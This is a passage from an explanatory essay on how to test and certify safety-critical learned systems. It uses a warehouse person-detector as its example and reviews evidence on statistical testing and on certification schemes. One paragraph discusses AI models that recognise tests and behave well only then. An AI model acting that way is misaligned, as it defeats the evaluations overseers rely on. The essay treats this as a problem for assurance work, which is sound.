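| 2 | 63,000 | 315 | 39% | 97% |

A detector twice as good as Property B requires will usually fail these tests, so the company needs one much better than the limit. The company must also choose its test in advance. If it plans a test that allows no misses, sees one, and then extends the test to 47,400, the chance that a detector exactly at the limit passes rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

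The test need not endanger anyone, since a person can drive while the camera records. But the company has to find out about each miss, and a worker whom neither the scanner nor the camera detects does not appear in the vehicle's log. The company would need a second source, such as tags on work clothes or cameras on the ceiling. Nearly all the effort goes into collecting and labelling the recordings, since a detector that takes 0.1 s for each can process 30,000 of them in 50 minutes.

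### Much lower failure rates

Halving the permitted failure rate doubles the testing required. Suppose the company claims that a safety function in continuous use has less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), the loosest rate that IEC 61508 associates with SIL 3. At that rate, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−T/10,000,000), which falls to 5% at about 3 × 10⁷ hours, or 3,400 years for one vehicle. A thousand vehicles would need 3.4 years, during which nobody could change the software. A target of at most one collision in ten years would require only 30 vehicle-years without a collision, or 30 vehicles for a year.

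Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* includes such calculations for aircraft. If the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight is 1 in a billion, a single test unit would run for over a million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 units would need 114 years. Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical testing cannot establish such rates. Engineers must either accept less demanding requirements or stop trying to measure whether software meets the strict ones, and Butler and Finelli liked neither option.

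They allowed one exception, for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes 0.1 s, the million years shrink to 1.32 years. This exception only partly helps the camera detector, because engineers can replay recordings quickly but can't make independent encounters happen faster.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a degree of belief and updates it on the evidence. An observer with no prior opinion who sees a program run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will fail within the next t hours. An observer who believes after 1,000 hours of failure-free testing that a program will probably run for a million more must have more or less believed it at the start. If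 the same observer with no prior opinion saw the detector handle 30,000 encounters without a miss, she should give even odds of a miss in the next 30,000, which one vehicle would meet within 150 days.

Littlewood and Strigini also considered good development methods, proofs and experience with similar products as evidence. They found that combining these sources helped, but not enough to validate ultra-high dependability in complex software. Their arithmetic doesn't depend on who or what wrote the program, so it also applies to learned systems.

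The pessimism about measuring software reliability concerns very low failure rates. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argued that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Property B looks like a case where measurement is practical. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the recommendation is strongest for validation at SIL 4, even though another part of the standard states that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

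### When the test differs from the warehouse

The figure of 30,000 applies only if the test encounters resemble the ones the vehicle will have in use. Suppose the detector misses 1 in 50,000 people on the day shift and 1 in 50 on the night shift, and one in ten encounters happens at night. If the company tests only by day, the detector has a 55% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without a miss. In use it will miss about 1 person in 500, which is twenty times the limit.

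Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, adds that for complex systems such as driverless cars, nobody can fully describe how often each kind of input occurs, so a measured failure rate only approximates the real one. The company can reduce the problem by sampling every shift and aisle in proportion to its use. To show that Property B holds separately in each of ten conditions, it needs 300,000 encounters.

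With language models, the wording of a request is one of the operating conditions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer service and general assistant tasks. They wrote five paraphrases of each instruction and deliberately made some of the software tools fail. Most models still performed well when tools failed, but many did worse when only the wording changed. If a tester uses one wording per task, her results may not apply to customers who ask for the same thing differently.

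The 30,000 encounters must also be independent. If a hidden person stays in view for 5 s and the camera takes 20 pictures a second, each encounter yields 100 pictures, so 30,000 pictures come from only 300 encounters. If the product misses no one in those 300 encounters, they support an upper limit of 1 in 100 on its miss rate, not 1 in 10,000. The company should count encounters rather than pictures, and spread them over many people and days. If all 30,000 encounters involve the same 60 workers, there is a 55% chance that none of them has a given trait shared by 1 person in 100.

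Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, switching off the models' deliberate randomness where they could. Models that could solve a task often didn't solve it on every run, so a tester who runs each task once learns little about how reliably the model does that task. Running one task five times is also no substitute for testing five different tasks.

### Attackers and models that recognise tests

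The calculation assumes encounters happen by chance, but an attacker chooses them. If the detector misses 1 in 10,000 jacket patterns, a thief who finds one of those patterns can wear it every night. A larger random sample is little help in assessing this risk. The company needs people to search for such patterns with the knowledge and tools a thief might have. They can report how hard they searched and what they found ("three experts found nothing in six weeks"), but not a failure rate.

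Separate teams can also miss an attack that neither is responsible for checking. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US Department of Defense and its contractors, describes a security team that looks for familiar software vulnerabilities while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Both can approve the robot without anyone checking whether a misleading image could make it move dangerously.

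A model may also pass a test because it has memorised it. In *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, a study of AI safety components in machinery, Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026) point out that assessors often use fixed test pieces, such as a black cylinder that a sensor must detect. A learned system could memorise a regular catalogue of such tests, and passing them would then be meaningless. One of their suggestions is that certifiers build datasets that represent the intended use but that the developer has never seen. If a detector does much better on the published tests than on the secret ones, memorisation is a likely reason.

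Keeping test questions secret helps less if a model can recognise that it is being tested and then behaves differently, which Anthropic acknowledges is possible for its own models. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, 30,000 clean results show only how it behaves in tests, and so would 3 million. Testers would need tasks that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary work, and would have to compare the results with records of its behaviour in use. That comparison would reveal only failures common enough to appear in the records. The problem is less worrying for a camera detector, though it could still come to rely on an accidental cue, such as the floor markings in the test hall.

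### What carries over to a new version

Retraining changes many of a network's weights at once, so a detector that gets better at spotting people in dark overalls may get worse at spotting people who crouch. Littlewood and Strigini noted that even in ordinary software, a bad repair can make a program less reliable by any amount. They saw no way to gain confidence in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

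Frequent updates leave no time for that. If the company retrains the network every month, one vehicle collects about 6,000 encounters with each version. Even with no misses, those encounters support an upper limit on the miss rate of only 1 in 2,000. The company can reuse evidence that doesn't depend on the network.

| Evidence from the old version | Use for the retrained detector |
|---|---|
| Braking and speed tests | Still valid if the brakes, limits and control software are unchanged |
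| Hazard analysis and description of the warehouse | Still valid while the work there stays the same |
| Labelled recordings of encounters | Can test the new version if nobody trained on them and the camera hasn't moved |
| The old miss rate | Describes the old version only |
| Attacks that people tried | Worth repeating, along with a new search |
| Monitoring records | Show which conditions occur, but not how often the new version misses people |

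The recordings are the most valuable item because they replace 150 days of collecting with 50 minutes of computing. But if engineers study the misses and retrain the detector until it passes, the recordings have in effect become training data. Repeated attempts are a problem even if nobody looks at the misses. If the company ran separate tests on ten versions, each exactly at the limit, and allowed no misses, there would be a 40% chance that at least one version passed. The company should therefore seal some recordings until the final test and keep adding new ones.

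Recordings work for the detector because it only watches, but they work less well for an AI agent, whose actions change what it sees next. If the agent cancels a different booking from the one in the recording, the test needs a simulated or real booking system that responds to that choice.

A team's past successes are also weak evidence that its next product will succeed. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all n previous uses, an observer with no prior opinion should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good versions, that is 11/12, or about 92%. This helps the company decide whether version eleven is worth testing, but a 1 in 12 chance that the detector falls short is far too high to skip the test.

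Newer models aren't better in every respect. Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of releases brought only small gains in overall reliability, while accuracy rose much more. On the general assistant tasks, some of the latest models were worse than earlier ones at identifying their own wrong answers.

Some systems keep learning after release, so they have no fixed version to test. Kapusta and colleagues call for repeating the checks at regular intervals or after particular events, and say that assurance depends on this continuing. For the warehouse, such an event might be a new camera, a new uniform or a rise in near misses.

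### A failure limit set by an authority

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) is the most direct recent proposal for certifying a learned system's failure rate. In the first stage, a public authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of input changes the system must withstand, ε. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit because setting either one means accepting some accidents. In the second stage, the developer uses the statistical tools RoMA and gRoMA to calculate an upper bound on the actual failure probability. The system passes only if this bound is no higher than δ.

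For the camera detector, the second stage would run as follows:

1. Choose images of people that the detector classifies correctly.
2. Make many random changes to each image within ε, such as added glare or noise.
3. For each changed image, record the score of the strongest wrong answer.
4. Check whether these scores follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, and transform them if they don't.
5. Use the curve to estimate how often a random change would produce a mistake.
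6. Average the estimates over all the images, and add a safety margin from a formula called Hoeffding's inequality.

The first stage fixes a weakness of UL 4600, which lets the developer set its own safety target. The second stage requires no access to the model's internals, and anyone with the same δ and ε can repeat the test and challenge the certificate. Levy and Perl also require a new certificate after a material update. But the calculation has several weaknesses.

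The calculation leaves out ordinary misses, because the procedure starts from images that the detector gets right. If the detector misses 200 of 10,000 people in unaltered images, the calculation uses only the other 9,800. The result could be close to zero even though the detector misses 1 person in 50. The developer would have to measure that rate separately and add it to the result.

Another problem is the assumption that the scores follow a normal curve. On that curve, a probability of 1 in a billion lies about six standard deviations from the average, but a few thousand altered images will hardly ever include one beyond four. The scores can therefore look normal in the sample but depart from the curve further out, where the failures are. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the guarantee fails if the scores aren't normal, and that random sampling can miss a small but catastrophic set of inputs.

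In earlier work on small aircraft networks, RoMA's estimates reportedly came within 1% of the exact values. In a test on language models, it estimated 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. That is close enough for many purposes, but the difference of 0.17 percentage points is 17 times the miss rate that Property B allows.

Their worked example, an automatic braking system for cars, also mixes units. It sets δ at 1 failure in a billion operating hours, but the tools estimate failures per image. If an error on any one image counted as a failure, then at 10 images a second, or 36,000 an hour, the limit per image would have to be about 36,000 times stricter.

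The safety margin alone makes the example impractical. With Hoeffding's inequality, the number of samples needed for a margin m, with a chance α of being wrong, is:

n = ln(1/α) / (2m²)

For Property B, m can be at most 0.0001 even if the estimated miss rate is zero. At 95% confidence, n is about 150 million, compared with 30,000 for counting misses. For a limit of 1 in a billion at 99% confidence, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸. A computer that tested a million images a second would take over 70,000 years. Levy and Perl say the inequality is conservative and a developer can calculate n in advance, but they don't calculate it. They call the braking example a proof of concept and did not run it on a deployed system.

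The first stage could work without the second. An authority could set the limit for warehouse detectors at 1 miss in 10,000 and have an assessor count misses in 30,000 encounters. This would be slower than altering images on a computer, but it would measure the miss rate, which is what workers care about. Neither method covers attackers, whom Levy and Perl exclude.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

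Burton thinks a measured failure rate will typically not be enough and describes three further kinds of evidence. Engineers can test the model for particular weaknesses, such as errors that come in long runs. They can add measures that catch its errors during operation, and they can improve the design or the training data. None of these four kinds of evidence is usually convincing alone, and some "leap of faith" remains between the combined evidence and the real failure rate. The aim is to make that leap as small as possible.

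Combining evidence doesn't always reduce the amount of testing. Suppose the detector misses 1 person in 1,000, and a heat sensor catches nine out of ten of those misses. Together they miss 1 in 10,000. But to show at 95% confidence that the heat sensor catches at least 90% of the detector's misses, the company has to see it catch 29 in a row. At 1 miss in 1,000, collecting 29 takes about 29,000 encounters. Engineers can collect misses faster by staging difficult cases, such as people in dark overalls crouching behind boxes, but they then have to argue that the heat sensor does as well on ordinary misses as on staged ones.

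Two camera detectors may miss the same people, just as reviewers and auditors may miss the same problems when they work from the same incomplete list. Suppose 1% of hidden people wear dark overalls in poor light, and each detector independently misses 10% of them and nobody else. Both detectors will then miss the same person once in 10,000 encounters, although multiplying their overall miss rates would suggest once in a million. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

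Locherer and colleagues ask how an assessor could judge evidence of this kind. The EU's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires a notified body to assess safety components that use machine learning. The notified body can examine a sample of the product, the manufacturer's quality system, or each individual unit. A buyer would learn least about the detector from an examination of the quality system, though Locherer and colleagues read the AI Act as adding checks on the datasets and, if necessary, the model.

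The regulation refers to "self-evolving behaviour" without defining it. Locherer and colleagues point out that the term could cover any trained system, or only one that keeps changing after release. Two readers could therefore put a detector that stays fixed between updates in different categories.

Locherer and colleagues propose that manufacturers give the notified body an assurance argument (their term for a safety case), although neither law mentions one. Like Burton, they want measurable claims, different kinds of evidence and checks during operation. For example, if a detector misses the same person in five pictures in a row, that could trigger an investigation into whether the safety argument still holds. Burton sets out in equations what the evidence must show, whereas Locherer and colleagues concentrate on making it quick to assess. Neither paper demonstrates a failure rate for a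 real detector.

Locherer and colleagues expect large companies to manage the work more easily than small ones, which may lack the staff and money. Monitoring also has to take place in the customer's building, which some customers may not want. If the warehouse operator refuses to share its records, the company may not learn that its detector has started to miss more people.

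## Whether certification has gone with safer outcomes

One vehicle would take 150 days to encounter 30,000 hidden people in a test, so a warehouse manager has good reason to ask whether a certificate could replace part of that test. A certificate can be decent evidence of safety without guaranteeing it, just as an insurer can learn something from a clean driving record even though the driver may still crash.

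Suppose vehicles from certified companies injure half as many people as other vehicles. The standard may have led those companies to build safer vehicles. There may instead be a selection effect, where careful companies were more likely to seek certification and would have built the same vehicles without it. Or the certified companies may sell mostly to warehouses with wide aisles and few people, where any vehicle would cause few injuries.

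A buyer gets a safer vehicle whether the standard made the supplier careful or attracted one that was already careful. But the difference matters a great deal to a lawmaker who wants to make certification compulsory. If the standard only attracts careful companies, forcing careless ones to get certified makes nobody safer and makes it harder for buyers to tell the two apart. And if the safety record is due to wide aisles, a buyer with narrow aisles can't rely on it.

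### The record of aviation software

Aviation is the usual example of a field where software standards seem to work. Daniels wrote in 2014 that nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software failure. Graydon and Holloway find arguments of this kind unconvincing. Developers who take great care might both follow the standard and write safe software, in which case their care, rather than the standard, would explain the safety record.

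Nobody has measured how strongly conformity to the standard correlates with safety. The correlation would be hard to measure because the worst accidents are rare, developers have worked to several versions of the standard, and there are anecdotes about lenient assessors. Regulators also expect nearly all airliner software to meet DO-178C or an equivalent, so there is hardly any uncertified software for comparison.

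Safe outcomes are partly due to people and equipment outside the software. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) describes a Boeing 777 that left Perth in August 2005 and whose pilot received warnings that it was flying too fast and also about to stall. The computer had recorded a sensor failure, but because of a software flaw it did not check the sensor again after the power was switched off and on. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth. A year earlier, a software failure had cut off voice contact between a control centre in California and the aircraft in its area. Aircraft came too close to each other at least five times, and only their onboard collision warnings prevented a crash.

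Neither incident appears in a record that counts only lost airliners. A warehouse vehicle with software of the same quality but no pilot might have a much worse record.

The record has also got worse since Daniels wrote. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software broadly met its requirements, so the crashes fit the view that DO-178C can ensure that software meets its requirements, but not that those requirements are safe.

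### Injuries at certified workplaces

Certification is easier to study in workplace safety, because injuries are common and many similar workplaces have no certificate. Researchers have mostly studied OHSAS 18001, which BSI published in 1999 and ISO 45001 has since replaced. It covers how an organisation manages health and safety at work. It is a reasonable precedent for AI because ISO/IEC 42001 is also a management-system standard.

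The most favourable evidence comes from *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024), which combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The researchers matched certified establishments (roughly 300, according to BSI's *Prioritizing people*) with similar uncertified ones and compared how injuries changed in each group. They estimated that certification cut injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24%.

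In an invented example, two groups of plants each start with 5 injuries a year per 100 workers. The uncertified group falls to 4.5, perhaps because machines everywhere are getting safer, and the certified group falls to 3.6. The comparison attributes to certification the 20% difference between 4.5 and 3.6, not the whole fall from 5.

This method removes differences between the groups that stay constant, but not those that change over time. If a plant hires a new safety director who both cuts injuries and applies for the certificate, the method counts the reduction as an effect of certification. Viswanathan and colleagues also found that the standard attracted establishments that already had fewer injuries than comparable ones. A US buyer could therefore take the certificate as a sign of a safer workplace for both reasons.

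Certifiers have an interest in this result. Bureau Veritas, which sells such certificates, says an association of certification bodies supplied the certification data. But the injury data came from the government, so the certifiers could not have improved those figures.

Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues (2019), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents*, found a much weaker connection in Spain. They used a government survey published in 2010 that covered 5,147 firms, 1,898 of them certified.

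| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Other firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor, all sectors | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious, all sectors | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal, all sectors | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Minor, construction | 104.6 | 185.6 |
| Serious, construction | 0.64 | 5.33 |

The differences in minor and serious accidents across all sectors could easily be due to chance. The differences in construction are statistically significant, but the certified builders were also larger, and larger firms in the survey tended to have fewer minor accidents per employee. After adjusting for sector and size, the researchers found that certified firms had slightly fewer minor accidents. Certification, sector and size together explained less than 5% of the variation between firms.

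The difference in deaths is also statistically significant, but certified firms had the higher rate. The difference is concentrated in mining and manufacturing, where certified firms had 2.07 deaths per 1,000 employees and the others had 0.03. This does not establish that the standard causes deaths. Deaths are rare enough that a few bad accidents can produce a large gap, and the survey covered each firm only once, so a firm may have sought certification because somebody had died there.

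Spanish firms in dangerous sectors were more likely to hold a certificate. In construction, 45% of the firms were certified, compared with 29% in public administration and education. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues suggest that firms in dangerous work are under pressure to look responsible, and that some adopt the standard without changing much in practice.

This doesn't contradict the American finding. Plants in dangerous industries may seek certificates more often, while within each industry the safer plants are more likely to seek them. A buyer who compares a certified builder with an uncertified school will think the certificate is worthless, so she should compare certified builders with uncertified ones.

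The Spanish figures are also open to doubt. They come from interviews with managers, and the researchers checked the answers against other records only where possible. More than a third of the firms counted as certified, which seems high for a sample in which over a quarter had fewer than ten employees.

Smaller studies have had mixed results. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues cite a study of 149 Spanish firms that found fewer accidents after adoption, and studies of six Iranian and four Colombian companies that found no effect. With only four or six companies, a researcher would probably miss a 20% improvement.

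Quality standards, which aren't meant to improve safety, may have a weaker effect on injuries. Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, studied nearly 1,000 matched companies in California, some of which had adopted ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management. Injury rates fell slightly among the adopters, but the total cost of injuries did not. *From Quality Control to Labor Protection* compares 92 countries from 1993 to 2012 and associates 1% more ISO 9001 certificates with a 0.04% lower injury rate. If that relationship held over a larger range, a country that doubled its certificates would have an injury rate about 3% lower. Because the comparison uses national totals, it can't show whether the certified firms were the ones that improved.

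The American result is good evidence that management certificates reflect more than paperwork. But it is an average across workplaces, and a certified plant can have 20% fewer injuries than it otherwise would and still have a press that doesn't stop in time.

### Security certificates and vulnerabilities

Critics have long doubted that Common Criteria certification is more closely linked to outcomes than certification to a management standard, even though it applies to products. According to FCW's *GAO* (2006), the US Government Accountability Office criticised the body that ran the American scheme for offering no metrics or evidence that it made products more secure. Evaluations also took so long that agencies often found only older versions of a product on the certified list.

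A year later, Route Fifty's *Under attack* (2007) reported that vendors and security experts agreed the scheme had not made government software more secure. The director of product certification at Symantec, a security company, said, "We're just going through the motions." Vendors pay for these evaluations, so they have a reason to complain. The security experts had a different complaint, that evaluators checked paperwork instead of the product.

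That complaint would explain a lack of effect. The overwhelming majority of reported vulnerabilities come from how programmers wrote the code rather than from the design, according to the summary of the National Academies' 2007 report. An evaluator who mainly reads design documents will not find mistakes in the code.

Software certification in general has "a mixed record", according to the report, with some schemes largely ineffective and some counterproductive. A scheme can do harm by slowing repairs. The National Research Council notes that delays in testing and certifying patches often leave medical devices open to computer worms. A hospital may then have to choose between a certified device with a known vulnerability and a patched one that isn't certified.

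None of this measures the effect of the Common Criteria. The critics were giving opinions, almost twenty years ago. Counting known vulnerabilities would not measure that effect either, because attackers and researchers look hardest at widely used products, and a certified product that nobody studies will appear secure. A fair test would give equally skilled teams the same amount of time to attack certified and uncertified products of the same type.

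### Auditors paid by the firms they audit

An assessor's finding is reliable only if she has good reason to report what she saw. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, a study in the Indian state of Gujarat, where heavily polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions every year. The rules were strict on paper. The regulator had to recertify auditors every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose the right to work.

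Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit. Doing one properly cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile factory, the most common type of plant in the study. Many auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers and the regulator changed the arrangement in four ways:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
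2. They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' more closely earned more.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading within the legal limit, often one just below the limit, which was less likely to attract attention. Under the new one, false reports of compliance fell by 80%. The plants then polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and the dirtiest plants cut their emissions the most.

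Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time. When Duflo and colleagues compared these auditors' reports, they found that the same auditor tended to report more truthfully when paid from the pool than when paid by the plant. So the reform did not work merely by bringing in more honest people.

Duflo and colleagues made the changes as one package, so their trial cannot show how much central payment would achieve alone. They expected the parts to depend on each other. Without the repeat visits, for example, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. The trial also does not establish that 29% of certificates in other fields are false, because Gujarat's auditors were paid less than an audit cost to perform, and an accredited certifier in another country may have more to lose.

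But companies that want an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate also choose and pay their certifier. Accreditation provides some supervision, and a buyer could reasonably ask whether anyone independent repeats the certifier's checks.

### The PIP implants and what a certifier had to check

An assessor can also miss a problem because nobody requires her to look for it. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland, the notified body for the French implant maker PIP, assessed PIP's quality system and made eight announced visits to the company between 1998 and 2008. In 2010, the French authorities found that PIP had been filling implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved kind.

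Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had received PIP implants in 2008, had them removed and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud.

The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what the law on medical devices had required of the certifier, known as a notified body. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the Court held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or review the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The Court accepted that the purpose of the certifier's work was to protect patients, but left the conditions for liability to national law.

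A certifier could therefore do everything the law generally required without ever opening an implant. Patients who saw the certification mark probably would not have guessed this. The EU's later Medical Device Regulation requires notified bodies to visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples.

The warehouse company could commit the same fraud by having an assessor examine one detector and then shipping a cheaper one. This would be easier to catch than the silicone fraud, because an assessor can buy a vehicle under another name and check that its software is bit-for-bit identical to the version she tested, though someone would have to make that check part of her job.

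### How far a certificate should move belief

A buyer can combine these considerations in a short calculation, shown here with invented figures. Suppose 70% of vehicles on the market have the safety property she cares about. Assessors certify 95% of the vehicles that have it. They also certify 40% of those that lack it, because the standard is weak, the assessor is lenient or the company has cheated.

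Of 1,000 vehicles, 700 have the property and 665 of those get certificates. Another 300 lack it and 120 of those get certificates too. The probability that a certified vehicle has the property is:

665 / (665 + 120) ≈ 0.85

The certificate raises the probability that a vehicle has the property from 70% to 85%. This is a useful increase, but about one certified vehicle in seven still lacks the property. The result depends heavily on the 40% figure.

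| Share of vehicles without the property that still get certified | Probability of the property if certified | Probability of the property if refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 11% |
| 20% | 92% | 13% |
| 40% | 85% | 16% |
| 60% | 79% | 23% |
| 80% | 73% | 37% |
| 95% | 70% | 70% |

In the last row, assessors pass good and bad vehicles equally often, so a certificate is no evidence that a vehicle is good. In most of the other rows, a refusal is more informative than a certificate. But buyers rarely hear about refusals, and a vehicle may lack a certificate because the company never applied.

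Certificates give buyers the least assurance about demanding properties that few products have. If only 20% of camera detectors miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 hidden people, the same certificate raises the probability of Property B from 20% to just 37%.

A second certificate helps only if its errors are independent of the first's. Under the original figures, a second assessor who runs her own tests would raise the probability from 85% to about 93%. If she relies on the same file and test report as the first assessor, it would stay near 85%.

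The Gujarat trial shows how much an assessor's incentives could matter here. The 29% is a share of all audits, so it can't directly replace the 40% in the example. But if half of the plants were over the limit and auditors passed 95% of the others, auditors would have falsely passed 58% of the offenders under the old arrangement and about 12% under the new one. A plant with a clean report would have a 62% chance of actually complying under the old arrangement and an 89% chance under the new one, with no change to the limit itself.

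### Outcomes under ISO/IEC 42001

ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, so certified companies have had little time to build a record. OHSAS 18001 had been out for 17 years by 2016, the last year in Viswanathan and colleagues' data.

Research on related safeguards is also thin. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies of how to hold people accountable for what language models do, and compared the measures in them with ISO/IEC 42001 and other rules. They found that researchers had argued for most of these measures without testing them. Technical papers measured errors such as false statements and bias, but governance papers did not measure how well human oversight works or whether people who are harmed get redress. The review does not compare certified companies with others, so it cannot show whether certification helps.

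Such a comparison would require both groups to record outcomes in the same way. Graydon and Holloway point out that if one company logs every defect and another logs only those it finds late in testing, their totals measure different things. American employers already report injuries to the government under common definitions. AI companies would have to agree on what counts as an incident. They would also have to count uses as well as failures, because a company with ten times as many customers will normally have more complaints.

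Researchers would also need the date and scope of each certificate, several years of data from before certification, and a list of companies that applied and failed. Companies may not want to publish any of this. Graydon and Holloway suggest a trusted broker who collects the records and removes the names before researchers see them. They also relay a proposal from McDermid to check whether products built to a standard's stricter levels contain fewer dangerous faults. If they don't, it is hard to believe that the stricter requirements make products safer.

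A lottery would separate the effect of the standard from existing differences between companies that seek certification and those that don't. A government could offer to pay for certification, choose at random among the applicants, and compare those chosen with the rest. But injuries are too rare for a small trial to detect a difference reliably. If 2% of warehouses had an injury each year and certification cut that by a fifth, researchers would need about 17,000 warehouses in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could get an answer much sooner by running both groups' detectors on the same sealed recordings and counting how many people each detector missed.
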